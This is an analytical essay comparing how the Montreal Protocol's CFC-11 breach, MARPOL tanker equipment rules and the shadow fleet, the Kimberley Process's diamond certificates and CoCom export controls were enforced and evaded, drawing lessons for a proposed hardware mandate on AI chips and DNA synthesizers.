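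The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) measures CFC-11 at sites far from any factory. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that its concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year from 2015 to 2017.

Emissions can be calculated from changes in concentration. Sunlight in the upper atmosphere destroys a little under 2% of the world's airborne CFC-11 each year, or very roughly 95,000 tonnes. Without emissions, the total in the air would fall by that amount. It was falling by less than a third as much, so emissions had to account for the difference. Montzka and colleagues estimated them at 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, compared with 54,000 for 2002 to 2012. The increase was 13,000 tonnes a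 year, give or take 5,000, or about 25%.

The slower decline in CFC-11 had several possible innocent explanations. One was that the winds that carry the gas into the upper atmosphere, where it breaks down, had weakened. Atmospheric models suggested that this could account for as much as half of the apparent rise in emissions. But it could not explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Gas takes about a year to mix across the equator, so a widening difference points to a new source in the north.

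Old foam might have been leaking faster, perhaps because builders were demolishing the buildings that contained it. For that to explain the data, the leak rate would have had to double in 15 years. Demolition should also have raised emissions first in the rich countries that had used most of the foam, yet American emissions had fallen.

The Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from Asia in autumn, provided further evidence. Two other industrial gases, both emitted heavily in eastern Asia, had risen and fallen together in its autumn samples since at least 2009. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it, and that the extra emissions likely came from eastern Asia.

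### Finding the source

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group that specialises in undercover work, approached Chinese foam manufacturers, and eighteen companies in ten provinces said they used CFC-11, which was cheap and made good foam. EIA's *Unexpected CFC-11 Emissions* blamed the rise in emissions on illegal production and use in China. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the New York Times had also reported that Chinese foam makers were using the gas. The Ozone Secretariat later said the likely reasons were price and alternatives that were hard to obtain and use.

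These admissions, from a few dozen conversations, established that the practice existed but not how many tonnes it involved. To estimate the amount, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, used measurements from stations much closer to the factories, at Gosan in South Korea and on the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both stations recorded spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air blew over them, and the spikes grew after 2012. The team used weather models to trace where the air in each spike had been, then calculated which map of emissions would best reproduce the measurements. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

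Eastern China's annual CFC-11 emissions were about 7,000 tonnes higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China* puts this at 40 to 60% of the global increase. A later review by the Protocol's scientific panel, *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), also gives a rise of 7,000 tonnes but puts the share at 60%, plus or minus 40, a range of 20 to 100%.

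Nobody has located the rest. The two stations pick up little from western China, and most of the world has no downwind station that could detect such emissions.

### Enforcement inside a member state

Article 4's trade ban did not apply to China, which had been a member since 1991. The ban had given China a reason to join, but it did nothing to make a foam factory in Shandong comply. Compliance depended on Chinese inspectors, who for several years either missed the illegal production or failed to stop it. A hardware treaty with universal membership could fail in the same way if local officials did not inspect data centres and laboratories.

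China inspected its foam industry in late 2018 and 2019, closed some illegal plants and announced tighter controls. The inspectors found little CFC-11 production. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) estimates from emissions that unreported production worldwide was 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, allowing for the large share of the gas that stays in the foam at first. If governments had relied on the inspections alone, they might have concluded that the problem was minor.

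Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to about their 2008–2012 level. The difference between the hemispheres narrowed, and the link with other Asian pollution disappeared from the autumn samples at Mauna Loa. These changes preceded the pandemic's slowdown of industry in 2020. Chipperfield and colleagues attribute 60 ± 30% of the global decline to eastern China.

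Montzka and colleagues credit stronger enforcement in China and elsewhere for the decline in CFC-11 emissions. That is probably right, but some producers may have stopped before the rise became public in 2018. Eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make alongside CFC-11, dropped suddenly in about 2016. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for both, fell in about 2017.

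The damage to the ozone layer was small. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the unexpected emissions from 2012 to 2019 totaled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes and would delay recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over the Antarctic. The delay could be longer if manufacturers put a lot of the gas into foam, which will leak it over decades. The treaty could survive several years of serious cheating because ozone loss builds up gradually and members had time to respond. Members of a treaty on DNA synthesizers might not have that time.

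### What the air can and cannot reveal

Scientists detected the breach without asking China's permission. CFC-11 spreads around the world, so air sampled in Hawaii contains evidence of emissions from factories thousands of kilometres away, which the factory owners cannot remove. Two independent networks took the measurements, which made it hard to dismiss the result as one government's accusation.

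Even so, the first paper appeared about five years after the rise began, and tracing part of the rise took another year. The same method has since worked less well for HCFC-141b, a foam-blowing chemical that members are still phasing out. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* found that global emissions grew by about 3,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, although reported production and use were falling. The regions with adequate monitoring accounted for only about 30% of emissions in 2020, and their combined emissions had, if anything, fallen. The study could not locate the source of the increase, which might have been old appliances or unreported production.

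After the CFC-11 affair, EIA (2021) called for a full review of how the Protocol monitors and verifies compliance. Progress has been slow. At their November 2026 meeting, the Protocol's members discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, and asked for more research. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

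The Protocol's legal exemptions may now be a larger source of emissions than cheating. It exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery* describes a 2026 study that put the figure at 3.6% for the rest of this century. Without new controls, the extra emissions could delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, several times the estimated global delay from the illegal CFC-11. A hardware mandate would have exemptions too, perhaps for military or research machines, and its drafters could also underestimate the leakage.

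Scientists can at least measure the gas that the exempt factories release. A hidden data centre of unguarded GPUs uses electricity and gives off heat, but it releases no distinctive gas that would spread around the world and be detected at a station in Hawaii.

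## Oil tanker equipment rules: certified ships, port inspection and false flags

The rules against oil pollution from tankers resemble a proof-checking mandate more closely than the Montreal Protocol does, because they require safety equipment on the ships themselves, while the Protocol restricted a chemical. They belong to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, known as MARPOL, which governments negotiated in 1973 and revised in 1978. The equipment rules also reached ships from non-member states, as long as they needed to use members' ports. Since 2022 the owners of a large fleet have found ways to trade without most of those ports.

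### Two rules for the same oil

Until the 1950s, a tanker that had delivered its cargo filled some of its tanks with seawater as ballast, to keep the ship steady, and washed the others with seawater. Oil clinging to the tank walls mixed with the water, and the captain pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts the clinging oil at about 0.4% of the cargo, or 400 tons per voyage for an average tanker. The world's tankers released a million tons or more a year this way, about twice as much as accidents did.

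One set of MARPOL rules limits what a captain may discharge:

- Within 50 miles of a coast, and in specially protected areas, the discharge may leave no visible oil on the water.
- Elsewhere, the ship may release at most 60 litres of oil per mile.
- Over a whole ballast voyage, it may release at most 1/15,000 of its cargo capacity.

The limit for the whole voyage is by far the strictest. For a tanker carrying 100,000 tons, the 400 tons of oil that once went overboard is 0.4% of the cargo. Under this limit the ship may release less than 7 tons, so the captain has to keep more than 98% of that oil on board.

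The other set of rules requires tankers to have certain equipment. Segregated ballast tanks hold only seawater and have their own pipes, so the ballast never touches oil. Crude oil washing cleans the cargo tanks with jets of crude instead of water, and the crew pumps the washings ashore with the cargo. Large tankers built before 1980 needed either segregated ballast tanks or crude oil washing. Those built from 1980 to 1982 needed segregated ballast tanks, and later ones needed both.

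Meeting the discharge limits meant handling oily water carefully, which could save $17,000 worth of oil per voyage. Oil companies supported the limits, but the saved oil belonged to whoever owned the cargo, so an independent shipowner had little reason to take the trouble. The equipment rules required segregated ballast, which added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to each voyage, with no economic benefit to the owner. Most shipping states opposed these rules and accepted them largely to head off an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more.

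Mitchell's *Regime Design Matters* (1994) finds that tankers complied far more with the equipment requirement than with the discharge limits. By the early 1990s, well over 90% of large tankers had the equipment required for their age. There is no equally good count for the discharge limits, because captains do not report illegal dumping, but oil-company surveys in the 1970s found average discharges well above the limit. Both rules covered the same countries in the same years and gave owners a strong financial reason to cheat, so Mitchell attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules.

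### Why the equipment rule worked

A patrol plane can photograph an oil slick only if it is overhead at the right time, and someone must then link the slick to a ship. The voyage limit looked easier to police, because a tanker that arrives to load with clean tanks has almost certainly dumped its oil. But the inspectors who could see those tanks were in oil-exporting countries, which had less reason to enforce the limit because the oil had usually fouled other countries' beaches.

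Prosecution was also difficult. Outside the coastal zones, a ship that exceeded 60 litres per mile was subject to the courts of its flag state, the country where its owner had registered it. Many owners use flags of convenience, registries such as Panama's and Liberia's that accept foreign-owned ships for a fee. A registry that prosecuted these owners would soon lose them to a more lenient one.

A missing ballast tank is much easier to find. An inspector in any port can look for it, even years after the ship left the yard. The owner also can't easily leave it out, because a shipyard would have to build an illegal ship, a classification society (a private body that surveys ships for safety) would have to approve it, and an insurer would have to cover it. There are few of each, and they have little to gain from the owner's savings. The rule was cheap to run because governments could rely on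 these existing bodies instead of paying for a new inspectorate. It also prevented most violations at the shipyard.

The equipment rule also gave enforcement powers to governments that wanted to use them. Mitchell (1994) credits the reduction in discharges to rules that took advantage of differences in what states wanted and were able to do. An importing country with popular beaches could detain a defective tanker until it no longer "posed a threat to the marine environment". Detention can cost the tanker's owner tens of thousands of dollars a day but costs other owners nothing.

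High compliance can still be a misleading measure of success. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, argue that governments mostly sign treaties that require little change, and that demanding treaties need strong enforcement. In their example, two states each start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

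The tanker rule fits that argument quite well, since it imposed a large cost on unwilling owners and carried a severe penalty. The evidence is stronger for segregated ballast than for crude oil washing. Washing recovers oil that can be sold, so some owners might have installed the equipment without a treaty.

### Tankers from non-member states

MARPOL took effect in October 1983, after ratification by at least 15 states with half the world's merchant tonnage. According to the US Coast Guard, new ships needed an international oil pollution prevention certificate from that month, and older ships had another year to get one. Article 5 requires members to apply the rules to ships from non-parties as far as necessary to ensure those ships receive "no more favourable treatment".

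Suppose an owner registered a tanker in a country that had never joined MARPOL, left out the segregated ballast tanks, and sent it to Rotterdam. Dutch inspectors could board it, ask for evidence that it met the MARPOL standard, and detain it if it did not. The owner could still use the ship between two non-member ports. But a tanker is an investment of about 25 years, and few buyers know at the start which routes they will need or who will want the ship second-hand, so it was less risky to build every tanker to the standard, whatever flag it would fly.

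In the threshold model's terms, the penalty for outsiders was losing access to members' ports, and coastal states could start imposing it without the treaty. The US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 1-81* (1981) set out how to enforce the equipment requirements of a 1978 US law on both foreign and American tankers, more than two years before MARPOL took effect.

Port inspections, known as port state control, became more effective once countries shared the results. Since 1982, European maritime authorities have pooled their records under an agreement called the Paris Memorandum, so a ship that fails inspection in one port is likely to be inspected more closely in the next.

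### Double hulls

American pressure had already shaped the 1978 rules. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes Britain as an early leader with a mild commitment to the environment and moderate influence. The United States later took over with much stronger preferences and far more power, and the stronger regime followed.

The pattern recurred after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. A double hull puts a second skin between the cargo and the sea, so a rock can tear the outer plates without releasing the oil. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 gradually phased in a requirement for double hulls on all vessels carrying oil in bulk in American waters, with full compliance due by 2015 (Maritime Reporter, 1994). In 1992, MARPOL's members adopted amendments requiring double hulls or an approved equivalent on new tankers from July 1993.

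Europe later pushed to retire single-hull tankers sooner, after one, the *Erika*, broke up off Brittany in 1999 and another, the *Prestige*, sank off Spain in 2002. The European Union set earlier deadlines of its own, and MARPOL's members twice brought forward the world timetable, to 2010 for most single-hull tankers. Other coastal states had reason to agree, because owners would send these ships to their waters if America and Europe turned them away.

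The American phase-in took 25 years because ships last a long time. Data centres often replace their GPUs after about five years, so a rule for new chips would reach most working chips faster. But five years is still a long time if existing chips can already cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent.

### The sanctioned-oil fleet

In December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies barred their shipping companies and insurers from handling Russian crude sold above a fixed price. Russia increasingly turned to the "shadow fleet", mostly old tankers that have obscure owners and operate without the usual Western services. Iran and Venezuela already used similar ships.

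S&P Global counted 591 shadow tankers in April 2024 and 940 in May 2025. The share without protection and indemnity insurance, which pays for damage to others, such as damage from an oil spill, rose from 60% to 82%. By September 2025 the count had reached 978, or 18.5% of the world's oil tankers, according to (Re)in Asia's *IUMI 2025* (2025). Of the fleet's new owners since 2022, 81% were newly formed companies, and 94% had only one ship. If that ship sank and spilled its oil, the owner might have no other assets to pay claims.

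These figures cover ships that had broken sanctions or seemed likely to, whichever country's oil they carried. The number serving Russia in any one month is smaller. The KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) found that Russia used 184 shadow tankers in October 2026, 65% of all the tankers it used. They carried about 3.6 million barrels a day, and 93% of them were more than 15 years old.

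Insurance papers are hard for outsiders to check. When KSE (2025) tried to check the insurance of about 14,000 tankers, it listed 141 insurers that flag states recognised but found only 42 public databases to search. In October 2026, 42% of the shadow tankers had Russian insurance. Most of those ships were under sanctions, so it is doubtful whether a foreign victim of a spill could collect compensation.

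Sanctions and MARPOL are separate. Russia, China and India all belong to MARPOL, but China and India never joined the Western sanctions. Most shadow tankers still have double hulls, because shipyards had nearly stopped building tankers without them by the time these ships were new. When the ships left the mainstream system, they kept this equipment but often lost reliable insurance, and independent inspection probably became weaker too. A proof checker built into a GPU might also survive resale, unless the new owner could disable it, and software is much easier to disable than a steel hull is to remove.

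### Boardings and the move to Russia's flag

Owners first tried to evade enforcement by changing flags. *Countering Shadow Fleet Activity through Flag State Reform*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes how this "flag-hopping" peaked in 2025. Some ships used registries with weak supervision, and others claimed a registration they did not have. The practice continues. KSE Institute found that, of 41 tankers that have carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025, 20 had come from Cameroon's or Sierra Leone's registry and 12 had already left Equatorial Guinea's.

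A false flag weakens a ship's legal protection against boarding. On the high seas, normally only the flag state has authority over a ship, but a warship may board one that it suspects of having no nationality. The power to check a ship's papers does not automatically include the power to seize the ship or its oil. On 13 November 2026, EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean, confirmed that its flag was false, and let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). On 1 December, another EU force boarded the *SOUFIA1* in the Arabian Sea, found that it was stateless, and also released it.

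European countries have seized more than a dozen suspected shadow tankers since the start of 2026, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). The US Coast Guard seized several in international waters in January and February for carrying Venezuelan and Iranian oil, according to *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish research institute PISM. The EU has also sanctioned the ships' owners, managers and insurers (Schuler, *EU Targets Shadow Fleet Shipowners, Managers and Insurers in New Russia Sanctions*, 2026). On 4 December 2026, France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed in Paris to coordinate more boardings and inspections. The agreement created no new legal authority to seize ships, and the United States was not listed as a supporter.

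This pressure has reduced the use of false flags, but many ships have moved to Russia's own registry. Wickenden (2026), in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions*, gives figures from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA):

| Russia's shadow fleet | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ships under false flags at the end of the month | 112 | 40 |
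| Russian-flagged tankers delivering oil | 20 | 62 |
| Share of the fleet's Russian oil carried under Russia's flag | 6% | 47% |

Russia's registry grew from 280 vessels to 382 between January 2025 and June 2026, according to CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026). RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* suggests that Russia had benefited from keeping its distance from shadow tankers, and fell back on its own flag as detentions increased and other registries turned the ships away. Some shadow tankers have since crossed the English Channel with military escorts. A navy can't justify boarding a Russian-flagged ship on the grounds that it is stateless, and a seizure could become a confrontation with Russia.

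So far enforcement seems to have changed which flags the tankers fly more than how much oil they carry. The shadow fleet carried 8.1% more Russian oil in October 2026 than a year earlier, although Russia's total seaborne exports fell by 6.2%. A crackdown on forged GPU certificates could have a similar result if sellers switched to genuine certificates from a government that had rejected the mandate.

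### Machines that never enter port

Shadow tankers load at Russian ports, and their main known destinations are China and India, which receive 30% and 15% of the fleet's oil. The destination of another 47% is unknown. Port inspection works when a ship needs to use at least one port that enforces the rule. It becomes much less effective when a large seller and its buyers can trade entirely through ports that don't enforce it.

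A data centre doesn't need even that, because its customers can use it remotely. A foreign laboratory can print DNA on a synthesizer that has no checker and post it in a small tube. Customs officers might intercept the tube, but the DNA would not show whether the synthesizer had a checker.

The shipyard check transfers to AI chips better than the port check does. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so a rule enforced there could reach buyers in countries that had refused the mandate, much as MARPOL reached shipowners who never intended to take part. The factory check fails once a state that rejects the mandate can make its own chips.

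## The Kimberley Process: how a certificate can hide where a good came from

An inspector can see whether a tanker has separate ballast tanks, but a customs officer can't tell who mined or profited from a rough diamond by looking at it. The Kimberley Process, an international scheme that began in January 2003, therefore has governments issue a certificate for every shipment. The scheme aims to keep conflict diamonds out of the trade. It defines these as rough diamonds that rebels or their allies use to finance wars against legitimate governments. Rebels in Angola and Sierra Leone had paid for their wars this way in the 1990s, despite UN sanctions.

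Nearly every country that mines diamonds has joined the Kimberley Process. Most of the scheme's failures have involved origin laundering, which means using papers to make a forbidden good appear to come from an approved source.

### From the mine to the cutter

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 2368/2002* (2002) reprints the scheme's founding document, under which each government runs the controls through its own laws. A stone from a small mine in Sierra Leone would reach Belgium as follows:

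1. A licensed miner sells it to a licensed dealer, who records the purchase.
2. An exporter takes a parcel of stones to a government office, which has to satisfy itself that they are not conflict diamonds.
3. The office seals the parcel in a tamper-resistant container and issues a numbered certificate with its weight, value, exporter and importer.
4. Belgian officials check the seal and the certificate, open some or all of the containers, and confirm receipt.
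5. If a trader sends the stones on to another country, Belgium seals them again and issues a new certificate.

The controls end once somebody cuts the stone.

Participants may not trade rough diamonds with states outside the scheme. This is a serious penalty, because outsiders have few other places to sell. India, a participant, cuts more than 90% of the world's diamonds and imported about 106 million carats of rough stones in 2025, according to IANS's *Kimberley Process plenary on global diamond trade kicks off in Delhi* (2026). (A carat is a fifth of a gram.)

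Governments also publish trade figures every quarter and production figures every six months. A country that exports far more diamonds than it mines and imports is probably selling diamonds from another country. Other participants can send a review mission to investigate, but only if the country consents. Participants make decisions by consensus, so any one of them can block a reform.

The seal shows that nobody has opened the container since the exporting office closed it, but not where the stones were before that. If smuggled diamonds enter the parcel before the office seals it, they travel the rest of the way as legal goods.

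### The Republic of Congo's exports

The Republic of Congo, a small producer next to the much larger Democratic Republic of the Congo, joined the Kimberley Process in 2003. The campaign group Global Witness, which had helped bring conflict diamonds to public attention, explained in *Kimberley Process Gets Some Teeth* that the scheme had admitted countries that had suitable regulations on paper without checking how they enforced them.

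A review mission visited the country in mid-2004. The country mined about 50,000 carats a year but exported between four and five million, according to Africa Confidential's *Caught out* (2004). Industry officials suspected that most of the stones came from across the border. On 9 July the scheme's chair removed the country from the list of participants.

Removal did not close every market. Global Witness (2005) found Lebanese customs records of $156 million worth of rough diamonds from the Republic of Congo. Lebanon was also outside the scheme, which doesn't forbid trade between two outsiders. But the Congolese government evidently wanted to return. It tightened its controls, and the participants readmitted it in 2007.

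### Ivorian stones with Ghanaian papers

Civil war broke out in Côte d'Ivoire in September 2002, and a rebel group, the Forces Nouvelles, took over the diamond fields. The UN banned Ivorian diamond exports in December 2005. In April 2006, the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire (2006) visited the fields with Kimberley Process specialists and found rebel soldiers controlling a large, hand-dug pit. The group estimated Ivorian diamond output at 115,000 to 214,000 carats a year, worth roughly $9 million to $23 million.

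The most important dealers in Ivorian diamonds had moved to neighbouring Ghana, whose exports had changed:

| Ghana's diamond exports | Carats | Value | Price per carat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 627,000 | $10.6 million | $16.95 |
| 2002 | 969,000 | $20.2 million | $20.88 |
| 2003 | 917,000 | $21.8 million | $23.76 |
| 2005 | 1,014,000 | $33.9 million | $33.42 |

The UN experts believed that diamonds from Côte d'Ivoire and Liberia best explained the increase. The volumes are weak evidence that Ivorian diamonds were involved, because most of the rise came before Côte d'Ivoire's war had properly begun. The 60% rise in prices between 2002 and 2005 is more suggestive, because Ivorian stones are similar in size to Ghanaian ones but of better quality. Rising world prices may explain some of that increase. Ghana's state marketing company said volumes rose because the war had stopped people from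 smuggling Ghanaian stones into Côte d'Ivoire.

Comparing production with exports had exposed the Republic of Congo, but it could not settle the matter for Ghana. Ghana appeared to calculate its production figures from its exports, so the two would match regardless.

In July 2006 officials in Dubai stopped a diamond shipment that carried a genuine Ghanaian certificate. A scientific examination concluded that the stones were not from Ghana. According to the UN Group of Experts on Côte d'Ivoire's *Report of the Group of Experts* (2006), the United Arab Emirates (UAE) still released them to the importer. Ghana's own valuers had flagged five suspicious shipments since 2003, but the marketing company had returned the diamonds to their owners without investigating.

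In November 2006, after the UN experts had published their findings, the scheme's members gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls. Africa Portal's *Killing Kimberley Conflict Diamonds and Paper Tigers* (2023) records that no diamonds could leave Ghana during that time without oversight by outside experts. Mali was also receiving Ivorian diamonds, but the scheme could not give it such an order because Mali had never joined.

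By late 2007, Kimberley Process specialists were developing "footprints" of Ivorian and Ghanaian diamond production, which are charts of how many stones of each size a deposit yields. A parcel with too many large stones for its supposed source deserves a closer look. But the method works on a whole parcel, so a smuggler who mixes a few foreign stones into a big local parcel will barely change the chart.

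Officials told Modern Ghana that a 2007 review of Ghana, which included photographic analysis of its diamonds, found no evidence of systemic violations. The new controls may have worked, the UN experts may have overestimated the earlier flow, or the smugglers may have switched to another route.

Something similar happened after rebels seized power in the Central African Republic in 2013 and the scheme suspended the country. The suspension stopped legal exports, but miners still needed to sell their diamonds. A UN panel estimated in 2014 that smugglers had since taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million. IMPACT's *False Consumer Confidence in Diamonds* (2017) describes Central African stones being sold legally through neighbours such as Cameroon. In May 2014 Belgian authorities seized parcels that had arrived in Antwerp from the UAE, and experts judged from the stones' characteristics that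 they were probably Central African. The scheme did not fully lift the suspension until November 2024.

### Mixed-origin certificates

Cutters buy diamonds by size and quality, so traders in Dubai or Antwerp routinely combine stones from several countries and sort them again. A certificate has to name the country of origin only when every stone in the parcel comes from the same country. Once a trader combines parcels from Cameroon and Angola, the new certificate can describe the origin as mixed. A smuggler who obtained Cameroonian papers for a stone from the Central African Republic then no longer needs buyers to believe it came from Cameroon.

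EU law makes re-export easier still. The exporter needs conclusive evidence that the stones entered the EU lawfully, but officials may accept a signed declaration as that evidence if the exporter belongs to an approved trade body.

Campaigners see the UAE as the worst case. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2017), which represents campaign groups within the scheme, calculated that African diamonds left the UAE with declared values 44% higher, on average, than when they arrived, four times the increase at competing trading centres. This suggests that exporters were understating values in Africa, which would reduce African governments' tax revenue. The increase doesn't show whether rebels had mined the stones, and mixed-origin certificates make that much harder to find out.

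### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

Zimbabwe's certificates had a different problem, because they could be truthful and still cover diamonds from fields where serious abuses had taken place. In 2008 the country's army took over the Marange diamond fields from small-scale miners, and Human Rights Watch reported that soldiers killed more than 200 people. A Kimberley Process mission confirmed serious abuses in 2009. But the killers were government soldiers rather than rebels, so the stones did not meet the scheme's definition of conflict diamonds.

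The members restricted exports from Marange instead of suspending Zimbabwe, then argued for two years about when to lift the restrictions. In June 2011 the scheme's chair announced that exports could resume, although the members had not reached consensus. The Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition (2011) protested that the scheme was "unable to hold to account participants that break the rules". That November the members approved exports from several Marange mines. Global Witness left the scheme a month later, arguing that its certificates gave buyers false assurance.

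The rule allowed the Marange sale, so a better seal or a more honest official would not have prevented it. In a hardware mandate, the equivalent failure would be a flawed specification.

### How much the scheme has achieved

Participants mine about 99.8% of the world's rough diamonds, according to the UK government's *Conflict Diamonds and the Kimberley Process*. That is excellent coverage, but defenders sometimes claim more. Gems2Jewellery's *Civil Society Questions the "Breakthrough"* reports campaigners' complaint that the scheme's chair, from the UAE, had called diamonds 99.8% conflict-free. The share of diamonds that come from member countries is different from the share that have funded no rebels, and all of Ghana's 2005 exports would have counted as coming from a member country.

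The better defence is that the scheme made smuggling more difficult. Even Global Witness (2006), during the Ghana affair, conceded that the scheme made it harder for diamonds from rebel areas to reach international markets. Sierra Leone's official exports rose from about $1 million in 1999 to more than $120 million in 2004, which allowed the government to tax much of the trade. Peace explains much of this improvement, since the wars in Sierra Leone and Angola both ended in 2002, before the scheme started. Certificates probably helped to keep the trade legal once governments controlled the mines, but probably did less where rebels still held them.

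*Why the Kimberley Process is not the answer*, from the Belgian research institute IPIS, argues that governments tend to play down weaknesses because they want others to accept their certificates. Governments also lack independent data for checking the basis on which other members issue certificates. In the cases of Ghana and the Central African Republic, much of the evidence came from UN investigators, who issued no certificates and so lacked this incentive to play down weaknesses.

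### Russian diamonds and the 2026 deadlock

Russia mines about a third of the world's rough diamonds by volume and belongs to the Kimberley Process. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its stones still carried valid certificates, because the Process's definition of "conflict diamonds" doesn't cover a government's war of aggression. The United States banned direct imports that year, but customs rules treated a Russian stone cut in India as Indian.

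The G7 countries and the EU closed that gap in stages. In January 2024 they banned direct imports of Russian diamonds. In March they extended the ban to Russian stones of one carat or more that had been polished elsewhere, and in September they lowered the threshold to half a carat. Importers then needed evidence of where a stone was mined, which a mixed-origin certificate can't provide. The EU planned to make importers use a traceability system but postponed the requirement more than once. African producers objected to an early plan to send rough stones through Antwerp for checking, because they would bear delays and costs for a dispute with Russia.

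Kimberley Process members met in New Delhi from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and again failed to agree on a wider definition of conflict diamonds, according to IDEX Online's *KP Again Fails to Agree on New Conflict Diamond Definition*. The main obstacle over the years has been whether to include violence by governments. The civil society coalition said that participants could not even agree on whether to acknowledge concerns about Russia. The members did adopt four decisions, on the secretariat's funding, its budget and the choice of future chairs, according to IANS's *India concludes Kimberley Process Plenary with focus on confidence, compliance and credibility* (2026).

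The industry has gone further on traceability. De Beers, a large mining company, runs a system that records scans of individual stones. Sellers also give warranties on their invoices, and a revised version of these covers polished stones and jewellery as well as rough. The transition to the revised version was due to end on 21 September 2026 (Nkomfe, 2026, *Diamond council reminds industry revised System of Warranties deadline is nearing*). A warranty is only the seller's word. A scan is better because it is tied to one stone, but it still depends on someone at the mine registering that stone honestly.

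### Certificates that stay with the device

A GPU can be identified more reliably than a diamond. The manufacturer can store a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and publish a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a certified device. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key, and the inspector uses the public key to verify the signature. Someone who copies the statement but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature.

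This would defeat two of the diamond trade's tricks. One is forging papers, such as the fake Congolese certificates that the Kimberley Process has warned traders about. The other is attaching genuine papers to the wrong goods, as in the shipment that reached Dubai, though this could still work if someone had extracted a key from a certified chip. A chip would also keep its identity if it passed through a chain of shell companies.

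Remote customers would need to verify more than a GPU's identity, because a data centre could keep one certified GPU to answer the challenges and run the actual work on unguarded ones. To prevent this, the signature would have to cover the job and its result as well as the random number.

A valid signature doesn't prove that its issuer was honest. A government that controls a chip factory could have it put valid keys into GPUs that lack a proof checker, and every foreign inspector would accept the chips. This is the same problem as in Ghana, and the remedy is similar. Someone independent has to open sample chips and compare the number of keys issued with the number of certified chips the factory made. At least one number has to come from a source other than the government, which could otherwise make them match. The need for these checks is one reason some proposed AI agreements include oversight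 of security-chip production.

Adopting states could at least respond more precisely than the Kimberley Process can. Once a trader has mixed and resold a parcel of diamonds, nobody can recall the bad ones. A state that discovers dishonest keys can stop accepting them, individually or by batch, without waiting for a consensus that includes the issuing government. The chips would still run in any country that kept accepting their keys or never checked them.

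## CoCom and the Toshiba-Kongsberg affair: Cold War technology controls

Unlike the Kimberley Process, which tries to establish where goods came from, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) restricted where they could go. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies used it to keep weapons and advanced technology from the Soviet Union and other communist countries. In its best-known failure, companies in two member states sold the Soviet Union machines for making ship propellers. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

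### An agreement without a treaty

CoCom was a political promise with no founding treaty and no legal force. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a "gentlemen's agreement". By 1988 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in Paris, where a secretariat of about a dozen people had a budget of roughly $500,000 a year.

Members kept three secret lists of controlled goods. One covered atomic energy, another covered munitions, and the third covered "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that wanted to sell a dual-use item to the Soviet bloc went through these steps:

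1. The company applied to its own government for a licence and described the item, the buyer and the intended use.
2. If the item was in the less sensitive half of the list, the government could decide for itself.
3. For anything else, the government asked CoCom for an exception, which needed the consent of every member. Members had 18 days to decide, and could take two more weeks.
4. The government issued or refused the licence, and its own customs officers and police enforced the decision.

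Sales between members had a separate check. The importing government could certify that the goods would not leave again without its approval.

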